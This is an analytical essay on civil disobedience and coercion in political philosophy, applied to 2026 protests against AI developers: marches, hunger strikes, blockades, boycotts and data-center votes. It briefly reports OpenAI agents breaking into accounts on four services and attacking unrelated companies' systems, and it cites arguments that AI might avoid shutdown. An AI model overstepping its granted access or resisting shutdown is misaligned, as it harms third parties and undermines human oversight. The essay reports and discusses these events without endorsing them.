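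Rawls's account of civil disobedience would not have covered the campaign, because the campaign made economic demands and relied on disruption. But he did not think people must always limit themselves to persuasion. He wrote that deeply unjust arrangements are "a kind of extortion, even violence," and that consent to them does not bind. He also mentioned "militant action" by people who reject the majority's idea of justice, but said little about it. Livingston thinks this category fits the later King better than civil disobedience does. If so, Rawls and his critics disagree less about principle than about whether the United States of the 1960s was nearly just. It is hard to see how it could have been nearly just when millions of Black southerners were unable to vote until 1965.

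Livingston's chronology is convincing, and he says that King's thinking developed gradually. King still asked for self-control and willingness to go to jail. In *Tough Love*, Livingston traces this combination to what King called "aggressive love," which requires people to confront an oppressor for the sake of their own dignity and to restrain themselves for the oppressor's sake. Philosophers who based civil disobedience on respect for law instead of love kept King's emphasis on restraint but lost most of his emphasis on confrontation.

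### Discipline as part of the strategy

Mantena explains why a leader planning to paralyze a city would still care so much about restraint. She contrasts two theories of how nonviolence works. Gene Sharp and Krishnalal Shridharani treated it as collective power, so the number of people taking part mattered most, and almost any method short of physical injury could count as nonviolent. Gandhi and King, she argues, practiced "disciplined action." They believed that political conflict arouses pride, fear and resentment, so a campaign that merely overpowers its opponents will harden their opposition and alarm onlookers. The reaction is milder if protesters visibly take the hardship on themselves.

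Gandhi required the organizers of a *hartal*, a one-day closing of shops, to announce it weeks ahead and leave shopkeepers alone on the day. He was pleased if some shops stayed open, because this showed that the others had closed by choice. He accepted economic boycotts for a just cause but opposed picketers who physically blocked an entrance.

Gandhi also thought discipline made mistakes easier to correct, because if a campaign turned out to be wrong, only the protesters would have suffered. This is plausible for a fast or a jail sentence, but less so for a boycott, which hurt Lancashire's spinners whether or not Gandhi was right.

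The best-known statistics support the theory of collective power. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared more than three hundred campaigns and found that nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often as armed ones, mainly because more people could join. But these campaigns were against governments and occupiers, and the successful ones often had majority support. Mantena doubts that the lesson applies to a minority in a democracy, which will have to live with its opponents afterward as fellow citizens.

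Her doubt is reasonable, though the evidence that discipline works in democracies is also mixed. Wasow's findings on white voters support the case for discipline. But in Chicago in 1966, marchers stayed disciplined while white crowds threw rocks and bottles at them, and much of the country was unmoved.

Discipline does not turn coercion into persuasion. In *Coercion, Resistance and the Radical Side of Non-Violent Action*, Aitchison questions Gandhi's belief that suffering alone converts opponents, and defends nonviolent action as coercive.

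### The coercive turn

Many theorists no longer think persuasion is essential to civil disobedience. In *Nonviolence and the Coercive Turn* (2021), a chapter in William Scheuerman's edited collection, Livingston begins with protesters who block highways, smash security cameras and throw tear gas canisters back at the police. He says some scholars widen the definition of civil disobedience to include such tactics, while others, such as Candice Delmas, call them "uncivil" disobedience.

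Robin Celikates has one of the widest definitions of civil disobedience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 2021 he counted massive disruption, property destruction and restrained force in self-defense as potentially civil, and excluded only paramilitary confrontation. Andrew Sabl's account from the same year is closer to Niebuhr's. He describes civil disobedience as a way to change who bears society's burdens by raising costs for adversaries, without undermining basic state functions such as providing public goods.

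Delmas's approach is clearer, because most people who hear "civil disobedience" think of King, so a wider definition lends his reputation to acts he refused to commit. Her approach also makes it easier to ask whether a particular uncivil act was justified, a question no definition can settle.

### A sit-in, a boycott and a blocked highway

The lunch-counter sit-ins fit Rawls's account of civil disobedience best. The students acted openly, did not hit back and went to jail, and the injustice was obvious. The fit is still imperfect, because Rawls wrote about laws and government policies, while in many southern cities the stores' own custom kept Black customers from the counters. The stores also had business reasons to give in. In Greensboro, North Carolina, where the 1960 wave of sit-ins began, Woolworth's started serving Black customers that July, after months of protest and lost sales.

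Bayard Rustin later observed that lunch counters were among the most "dispensable" parts of segregation. Because segregation there was easy to give up, a little coercion was enough to end it, which may make the persuasion look more powerful than it was.

A consumer boycott is usually legal, so it falls outside Rawls's definition of civil disobedience, even though it can cost a business more than a sit-in does. The democratic objection hardly applies to it, because citizens do not vote on where their neighbors shop and boycotters withhold only their own money. This suggests that the objection is to coercing public decisions rather than to coercion in general.

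Boycotters face a harder question about how to treat people who keep shopping. Aitchison defends some pressure on them, including public denunciation, because everyone in the group gains from a successful boycott whether or not they take part, and too many free riders will ruin it. His argument applies to the Birmingham patrols that shamed Black shoppers. But a shopper who thinks the campaign is a mistake is not a free rider, and denouncing her punishes her for disagreeing.

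King took Gandhi's side on this in *Stride Toward Freedom*. Livingston quotes King's line that "our method will be that of persuasion, not coercion" as a sign that King was at first reluctant to admit that nonviolence coerces. But in the book, the line follows King's advice not to force anybody to stay off the buses. It is about how to treat other Black residents, so it is poor evidence of what he thought about pressure on white officials.

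Blocking a highway is the hardest tactic to defend because the drivers usually did not cause the injustice and cannot end it. On Rawls's account, stopping them obscures the protest's message, and Gandhi's objection to blocked entrances would apply too. Aitchison considers an hour's delay an inconvenience and a week's delay coercion, though even an hour can be serious if an ambulance is stuck in the traffic.

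In April 1964 the Brooklyn chapter of the Congress of Racial Equality planned to stall cars on the roads to the New York World's Fair, to protest discrimination in jobs, housing and schools. Civil rights activists disagreed about the tactic. The national organization suspended the chapter, and other leaders condemned the plan, but King declined to join them. Hardly any drivers took part.

A year later, federal judge Frank Johnson allowed the Selma marchers to use the highway to Montgomery. He reasoned that the right to march on a public road should be in proportion to the wrong being protested. His ruling made the march lawful, but the same test is useful for unlawful protest. It would favor disenfranchised people who close a road for an afternoon over the Canadian protesters, who had just lost an election and closed a major trade route for days.

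### When each account allows coercion

Rawls gives protesters the least latitude. In a nearly just society, they may break the law to address the majority only after ordinary appeals have failed, and they should coordinate with other aggrieved minorities so that their combined protests do not cause too much disorder. They may not coerce anyone. He leaves room for coercion only in militant action, which he barely discusses.

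Markovits, Brownlee and Smith, in the work Aitchison discusses, permit enough coercion to bring a neglected issue to public attention. Aitchison also permits coercion to change the outcome if the domination is intense and entrenched, but he thinks protesters should not try to overthrow the political order, and should give truthful reasons and be accountable to the people they say they represent. He finds it easier to justify making a decision more burdensome than making it impossible, and he rules out the use of fear. For example, he thinks animal rights activists might be justified in damaging laboratory equipment, but not in sending scientists threatening letters or visiting their homes to intimidate them.

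In his last years, King accepted coercion when the majority would not yield to argument, provided protesters stayed nonviolent and left open the possibility of sharing power with their opponents later. Niebuhr judged coercion by whether it served greater equality and whether a less harmful method would work. He applied this test to the United States as well as to British India, because a majority of voters can also be a privileged group.

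## How protesters have put pressure on AI developers

People who want to halt the development of advanced AI have tried both persuasion and coercion. They have marched, fasted, locked office doors and quit their jobs. Their main targets are the companies that build the most capable AI models, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By early December 2026, none of the three had paused its work because of a protest. Boycotts of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and votes against data centers probably cost developers the most, but most of the people who took part wanted something other than a pause.

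### The groups and the split over breaking the law

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause their most advanced work for at least six months. Two months later Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, Netherlands, naming it after the letter. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and has since grown into an international movement with local chapters. Holly Elmore runs a separate organization called PauseAI US.

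PauseAI wants governments to agree by treaty to pause the most dangerous AI development, so that no company or country has to stop while its rivals carry on. Its members hold lawful demonstrations and lobby politicians.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, founded Stop AI in 2024. In KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025), interim leader Matthew Hall said the group demands a permanent global ban on developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) describes a press conference where other members also called for an end to work on artificial general intelligence, which would roughly match human abilities.

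Stop the AI Race asks for much less. It wants each frontier developer to promise to stop developing more capable models if every other major developer credibly does the same. A chief executive could make this promise without stopping any work right away.

Kirchner and Reichstadter left PauseAI because they wanted to break the law and PauseAI forbids it. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Reichstadter was well practiced in civil disobedience. In 2022 he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion decision.

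Before a court hearing in November 2025, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley, told KQED that Stop AI saw "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years." Elmore also fears extinction, but she describes her aim as democratic change by democratic means. PauseAI vets its volunteers and closely controls its messages to avoid being associated with extreme views.

If Kaufmyn's timetable is right, a treaty may well come too late. But a blockade might not work any sooner, and PauseAI needs the cooperation of politicians who may refuse to meet a group known for arrests. Still, most people who share Kaufmyn's fears have not acted as she has. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, sees a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates describe and their willingness to take drastic measures.

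### Marches and rallies

Most protesters have only marched or held signs, which a company can ignore. At the end of February 2026, PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug, led a march past the London offices of several AI companies. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports a crowd of hundreds outside DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Stop the AI Race held a protest in San Francisco in March, and members of Stop AI joined it despite their more ambitious demand.

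On July 11 marchers in San Francisco carried a "Stop the AI Race" banner between the developers' offices. Hunter estimates the crowd at hundreds. In one caption he counts only dozens holding signs outside OpenAI, but that caption describes a single photograph, so both figures can be right. The march took place on a Saturday, so it probably interrupted little work.

The "Freeze AI Now" protests of October 20 were more widespread, with rallies in 50 US cities and college campuses. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions had launched the organizer, a nonprofit called Irreplaceable, in August to express public anxiety about AI and press for federal legislation. The protesters wanted AI development to stop until the public and Congress could set rules for it. KQED counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. If that was typical, only about 1,200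 people took part nationwide, although rallies on large campuses may have drawn more.

Some of the signs in October said "Water For People, Not Data Centers" and "We Didn't Elect Big Tech." People carrying them may agree to a freeze for reasons that have little to do with extinction, and better rules on water or campaign money might satisfy them. Including these people helps organizers draw a larger crowd, but it makes crowd size a poor measure of support for a pause.

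None of the companies agreed to stop. The London and San Francisco marchers at least made direct requests of the developers, whereas the October protesters demonstrated at OpenAI's office mainly to address Congress.

### Hunger strikes

Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters in September 2025. He delivered a letter asking the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing frontier AI. He also wanted Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the danger to human life and call for an end to the technology. Amodei never replied. Reichstadter took only vitamins and electrolytes for thirty days, and said he stopped because his body was beginning to shut down.

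His fast inspired Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, and Denys Sheremet to hold another outside Google DeepMind's London office. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, to state publicly that it would halt the development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. Trazzi told Dazed that he had looked for a request Hassabis might grant within a couple of weeks. A close colleague of Hassabis apparently passed the letter on.

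Trazzi stopped after he fainted and two doctors advised him to end his fast, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). Sheremet fasted for longer, but he also stopped before Reichstadter did. *Business Insider*, *Futurism* and *The Verge* covered the hunger strike. UnHerd (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded.

The lack of a response to Trazzi is more surprising, because he asked for so little. But companies often avoid answering hunger strikers, whatever the demand, for fear of encouraging others. The strikers also could threaten only to harm themselves. Ambedkar had feared reprisals if Gandhi died, but nobody expected violence if Reichstadter or Trazzi died.

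On November 23, 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, began another fast outside Anthropic. He mainly opposes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or train better AI systems, which then do the same. Earlier that month, Anthropic had disclosed in a filing for its stock market debut that its technology had passed a threshold requiring precautions against such self-improvement.

Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, presents Callender's demands as a package. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) explains that he would end the fast if any one of eight conditions came true:

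- Anthropic puts a warning titled "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
- Anthropic halts all AI research and training, and spends at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.
- Governments ratify a treaty halting AI research and training.
- California or the federal government uses executive power to stop recursive self-improvement in the United States.
- Callender decides that he could use his time better, for example on ways to improve human thinking.
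- Somebody produces a credible new theory of how agents make decisions.
- Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
- His health declines past limits he has set.

Anthropic controls only the first two conditions, and the second would end its business as it now exists, so the warning is the only one it could bear to meet. Callender wants the text to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to gather resources or avoid being shut down. The text would also describe an incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into accounts on four services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

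The title sounds absurd as a product label, but Anthropic had already told investors something similar. In its stock market filing, the company warned that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Callender is asking it to tell customers too, and more prominently. Even this would do the company some harm, because customers read labels more often than investors read prospectuses. He says that if Anthropic agrees, he will take the same demand to OpenAI.

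A second protester, Sky Parker, joined for a planned four days, and several people sat with Callender around a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. Anthropic did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment. Callender was still fasting on December 2, his tenth day, and has said he could go without food for forty days or more.

### Blocked doors

On February 22, 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. Several refused, including Kaufmyn, and the police cited them and cut the chain. This was plainly obstruction, but it was a Saturday, so the company probably lost little work.

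Kaufmyn became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. The defense team wanted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify. He had once said that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us," and Kaufmyn gave this as one of her reasons for the blockade. In November 2025 a member of the team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater, but a judge quashed it the next month.

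In California, a defendant who pleads necessity has to show, among other things, that there was an emergency and no adequate legal alternative. Both are hard for Stop AI to show. The danger it fears was at least months away and might never come, and PauseAI was pursuing legal alternatives the whole time. Stop AI's best answer is that those alternatives were inadequate because three years of petitions and rallies have not slowed the companies. But if a court accepted this argument, almost any campaign frustrated by a lack of progress could use it to justify blocking a door.

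The jury convicted Kaufmyn. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* lists four offenses, including unlawful assembly and refusal to disperse. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety to achieve their ends. That was a harsh description of protesters who had sat still in front of a door, though a locked exit can be dangerous in a fire.

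Accounts of Kaufmyn's sentence differ. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* refers to two weeks in jail, and IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) to seven days. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) explains that the court sentenced her to fourteen days minus time served, which left about a week. She reported to jail on August 14, 2026, and is probably the first person to serve a jail sentence for protesting AI.

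Kaufmyn had said beforehand that she would accept the consequences and mainly wanted to get the message out. Her attitude resembles King's and fits Rawls's account of civil disobedience. The message reached few people at first. About twenty members came to Stop AI's press conference on the day of her trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. Journalists in several countries later covered her jailing.

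Another blockade took place on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading in the largest stock market debut on record. More than a hundred people demonstrated outside its headquarters. Many wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, while others feared a financial bubble, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Most had left by the time police arrested four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors. A police lieutenant said officers would release the four with tickets and court dates.

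In New York the same day, police arrested at least four people who tried to block the front door of the Nasdaq building in Times Square. These protesters also opposed the stock market debut, but they weren't asking for a pause. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*, their main worry was that pension funds would buy the shares and leave teachers and firefighters with the losses if the price collapsed. They also objected to the use of Anthropic's technology for war and surveillance.

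On August 10, students with different concerns occupied the lobby of a Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. More than thirty took part, under a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future," and police arrested thirteen after two hours. In *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, Wilkins quotes an organizer who spoke of jobs, clean drinking water, and technology companies' money in elections. The climate group Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT, which is better known for a boycott, organized the protest.

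### The QuitGPT boycott

Customers, employees and the towns where companies want to build can put pressure on AI developers through noncooperation. Unlike protesters who sit in doorways, these groups withhold something a developer needs.

QuitGPT began in early 2026 by urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. The organizers objected to the use of OpenAI's technology in immigration enforcement and to a large donation that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made to a political committee supporting President Trump. The campaign grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon. Anthropic had been the military's leading AI supplier until it had a dispute with the government over limits on how its models could be used.

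QuitGPT soon claimed well over a million participants, but that figure included people who had only signed a pledge or shared a message, so the number who stopped paying was smaller. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users. OpenAI has not published what the boycott cost it.

Protesters also gathered at OpenAI's headquarters. Platformer reports that by then OpenAI was back in talks with the Pentagon to add more safeguards to the contract, because an earlier attempt had failed to reassure the public. This is the clearest concession that a frontier developer has made during a wave of protest. The boycotters can't take all the credit, since employees and journalists were also criticizing the contract. The concession also concerned how the government would use OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could make it without slowing its research.

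The boycott could even have worked against a pause. Many people who left ChatGPT switched to Claude, which for a time was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also a frontier developer, so their money moved from one competitor to another. To reduce the total money available for frontier development, boycotters would have to give up all the leading products at once, which would be hard for people who use them at work.

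### Resignations and pressure from employees

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026 and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives." Two months later he joined the demonstration outside his former employer's headquarters. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, made a general appeal to employees in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If employees followed his advice, the companies would lose some of their most careful people and the reassurance their presence gives everyone else.

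An employee who takes this advice and quits may deprive the company of months of expertise. But she also gives up any influence she had there, and her replacement may care less about safety. Many worried researchers have stayed for this reason. Whether quitting or staying does more good depends partly on how many people quit, because a company can replace one researcher far more easily than half a department.

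Employees can put strong pressure on an AI developer when enough of them act together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. The directors could have held out, but they would have had almost no staff left. The employees were not trying to slow AI development, and many stood to lose money from a planned share sale if the company fell apart.

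Employees have also won concessions on narrower issues. In 2018 about four thousand people at Google signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over its approach to safety and refused to sign an agreement never to criticize it, although he expected refusing to cost him most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI released former employees from such agreements and let them keep their shares. No group of employees has yet gone on strike for a pause.

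The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 put similar pressure on studios, which were using AI rather than developing it. Writers stopped work for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI in scripts. The studios had no other supply of experienced writers, which gave the union leverage that the demonstrators outside AI offices lack.

### Votes against data centers

Developers need enormous data centers to train and run their models, and many communities do not want one nearby. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the centers in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures restrict construction in various ways and are binding, unlike anything marches or fasts have achieved.

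The democratic objection to coercive protest is weak here, because the opponents won a majority of the people entitled to decide. But they were voting mostly over higher electricity bills, heavy water use and air pollution, not over whether AI might kill everyone. A company could satisfy many of them by paying for its own power supply, or build in another county, and either way continue to develop more capable models.

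Organizers want to unite these complaints. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* compares AI campaigners with the climate movement, whose members disagree about much but all want to limit warming. It finds little cohesion between striking writers, towns fighting a data center and researchers who study the distant future of AI. A pause might give some of them a common goal, but it would do less for a town that already has a noisy data center, or for a writer whose studio uses last year's model.

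### The threat against OpenAI and the attack on Altman's home

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned the police that Kirchner, the Stop AI cofounder, was threatening to go to several of its offices and "murder people." According to Goldman, Kirchner had allegedly assaulted Hall during an internal dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. There were no reports of an attack on the offices. Kirchner then vanished and was still missing in April 2026. At the press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn pleaded on camera with him to get in touch.

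Stop AI has since said that it removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025 and that its current leaders are deeply committed to nonviolence. Reichstadter, whom nobody has accused of violence, evidently kept some ties to the group, since he appeared beside Kaufmyn at the press conference and was protesting with its members when police arrested him in November 2026.

On April 10, 2026, someone tried to firebomb Altman's house in San Francisco. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break the glass doors with a chair and threatening to burn the building. He had a manifesto warning of human extinction by AI, according to Fortune (2026). Two days later, police arrested two more people after a gun was fired near Altman's property, but it is unclear whether they were aiming at him.

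Moreno-Gama had some contact with both groups. He joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence. On Stop AI's public forum, he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The moderators told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

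Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, holds the wider movement partly responsible. She argues that if prominent people keep insisting extinction is imminent, some young, anxious follower will eventually take extreme action without being told to. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it would be wrong to blame such violence on the existence of groups that campaign for regulation or a pause. He points out that the Luddites, nineteenth-century English textile workers who broke machines, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns.

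Weiss-Blatt is probably right that frightening predictions can affect unstable people. But her argument also applies to the companies, since Altman talked about "lights out for all of us" and Anthropic included the risk to humanity in a stock market filing. If the danger is real, people have to be able to discuss it. The groups can reasonably control whether they tolerate talk of violence, and on the available evidence both had rules against it and Stop AI enforced its rule when Moreno-Gama asked about it.

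After the attack, some Stop AI members worried about being linked to it. But Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's five leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organizing had become more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do." King had made a similar argument in the *Letter from Birmingham Jail*. The argument may be true of many frightened people, but Moreno-Gama had found two nonviolent groups and, if the charges are correct, chose to attack anyway.

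## Whether the argument fits AI developers

Sizemore's hope that nonviolent organizing will draw frightened people away from violence depends on its having some chance of success. Niebuhr and King gave reasons to expect success against segregation. Activists seldom spell out how those reasons carry over to AI companies, but an argument on the same lines needs six premises:

1. Frontier developers are a privileged group.
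2. Persuasion alone will not make them pause.
3. They depend on cooperation that other people can withdraw.
4. Losing that cooperation can cost them more than pausing would.
5. If they gave in, AI would become less dangerous.
6. The cause is just by Niebuhr's standard, and these protesters are entitled to press it.

A mistake about the companies' dependence would make a campaign futile. A mistake about justice would make it wrong even if it succeeded.

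### Whether developers are a privileged group

AI developers benefit from the present arrangement. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion a month later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Developers have also competed with the blessing of the White House, which does not want to lose the country's edge over China, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

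AI executives differ from white Birmingham in one large respect. Human extinction would kill them and their families along with everyone else, and they know this, whereas segregation did not threaten the lives of the people who enforced it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Anthropic also acknowledged in its share prospectus that people "within our organization" worry about such risks.

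Self-interest should therefore make developers easier to persuade than segregationists were. It hasn't made them stop, probably for two reasons. A company keeps the profits from a new model but shares the danger with eight billion people. It also expects that if it stopped alone, its rivals would carry on and most of the danger would remain.

Niebuhr's theory fits poorly when a group acts out of fear of its rivals. A merely selfish group gives in once refusing harms its interests enough. But a company that keeps developing AI because it distrusts its competitors also needs some assurance about what they will do, which a boycott cannot provide.

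### What persuasion achieved in 2026

Persuasion did more in 2026 than Niebuhr would have predicted. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Within nine hours one Saturday, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Some industry leaders objected, resenting the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own (Huamani, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

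Anthropic then promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI also delayed its stock market debut while it worked on safety. Later that month, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

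On September 29, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported that by early December six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

Anthropic then took two steps that slowed its own work. In late November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

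Protest probably explains little of this. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of companies unrelated to their task. ABC News notes that the executives spoke up soon after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The company lost one researcher, so his resignation worked mainly as a public warning. Nobody had organized a boycott or a strike for a slower pace. The companies had reason to expect regulation, as the molecular biologists had in 1975, but they seem to have made these concessions largely voluntarily.

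The concessions were also small. Amodei thinks the law should make everybody wait 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic's own wait is at most a quarter as long. He has said that Anthropic's wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect the concessions to hurt the company much.

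Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the offer. He supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability, an assumption he considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing down while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice is to stop the car.

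No frontier developer has agreed to stop. Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable." OpenAI held back one model and released a stronger successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked the new model second overall that month. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to closer monitoring while they continue.

Shortly before the November announcement, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic would let evaluators in but take no other step on its own. This was slightly too pessimistic. He also found that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic has therefore promised investors that it will succeed at the same work it wants the law to slow down.

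Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In principle, good enough evidence could therefore bring about a pause without coercion. But the company would judge the evidence itself. Niebuhr thought that groups sincerely deceive themselves where their interests are at stake, and Anthropic has a great deal at stake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow and questions whether the industry should police itself.

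The record so far supports the claim that persuasion alone will not produce a pause in AI development, but not the stronger claim, common among protesters who block doors, that talking to developers is useless.

### What developers depend on

AI developers depend on other people for revenue, labor, investment, electricity and legal permission. A campaign's success would depend on whether it could get those people to withhold them.

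Individual subscribers are the easiest customers to recruit and matter least. Anthropic has 11,900 customers that each pay more than $100,000 a year, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). Each of them pays more than 400 people on a $20 monthly plan do together. But a business that has built a model into its daily work loses money by giving it up, so activists would first have to persuade or coerce it.

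Anthropic lost a very large customer in February 2026, when President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology because the company would not allow every lawful military use of its models. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute and said other customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections. It kept its limits and went to court. A developer can evidently bear a heavy loss when it cares about the issue, and Anthropic's leaders care a great deal about building AI.

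Researchers are much harder to replace than subscribers, and Amodei supplies some evidence of their power. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some recruits name a practice to fit in, which would mislead rival firms about its importance. Even so, if Amodei is right, a handful of people withholding their labor can influence a company on small matters.

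The power researchers have to halt progress by striking may not last. Anthropic told investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research. A strike by researchers would have stopped nearly all progress in 2023, but a strike will stop less as AI takes over more of their work.

**Investors.** OpenAI is far from profitable and its adjusted losses are widening (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), so it needs people to keep lending it money or buying its shares. Anthropic depends less on investors. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, it has $131 billion on hand, and a special class of shares lets its founders largely run the company however other shareholders vote. Most investors bought in because they expect fast growth, so they are unlikely to join a campaign to halt it.

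**Electricity and sites.** Opposition to data centers worries analysts who value AI companies. *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Lauricella's interview with the analyst Harrison Rolfes, includes it among the main risks Anthropic faces. If a single county refuses a data center, the project just moves to another county. Refusals across many states could make electricity scarce enough to slow training, but the people refusing would have to keep turning down offers of cheaper power and tax revenue.

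AI developers need legal permission, since none could openly train a model that the law forbade. Protesters don't grant this permission, so they can withdraw it only by changing what legislators or judges do. Legal permission is the only form of cooperation whose loss would stop every company in a country at once.

### What a boycott or a walkout would cost

If 100,000 people cancel a $20 monthly plan and stay away for a year, the company loses 100,000 × $20 × 12, or $24 million. That would ruin most businesses, but it is about 0.05 percent of OpenAI's annual revenue. OpenAI takes in that much about every four hours, and Anthropic does so in less than three.

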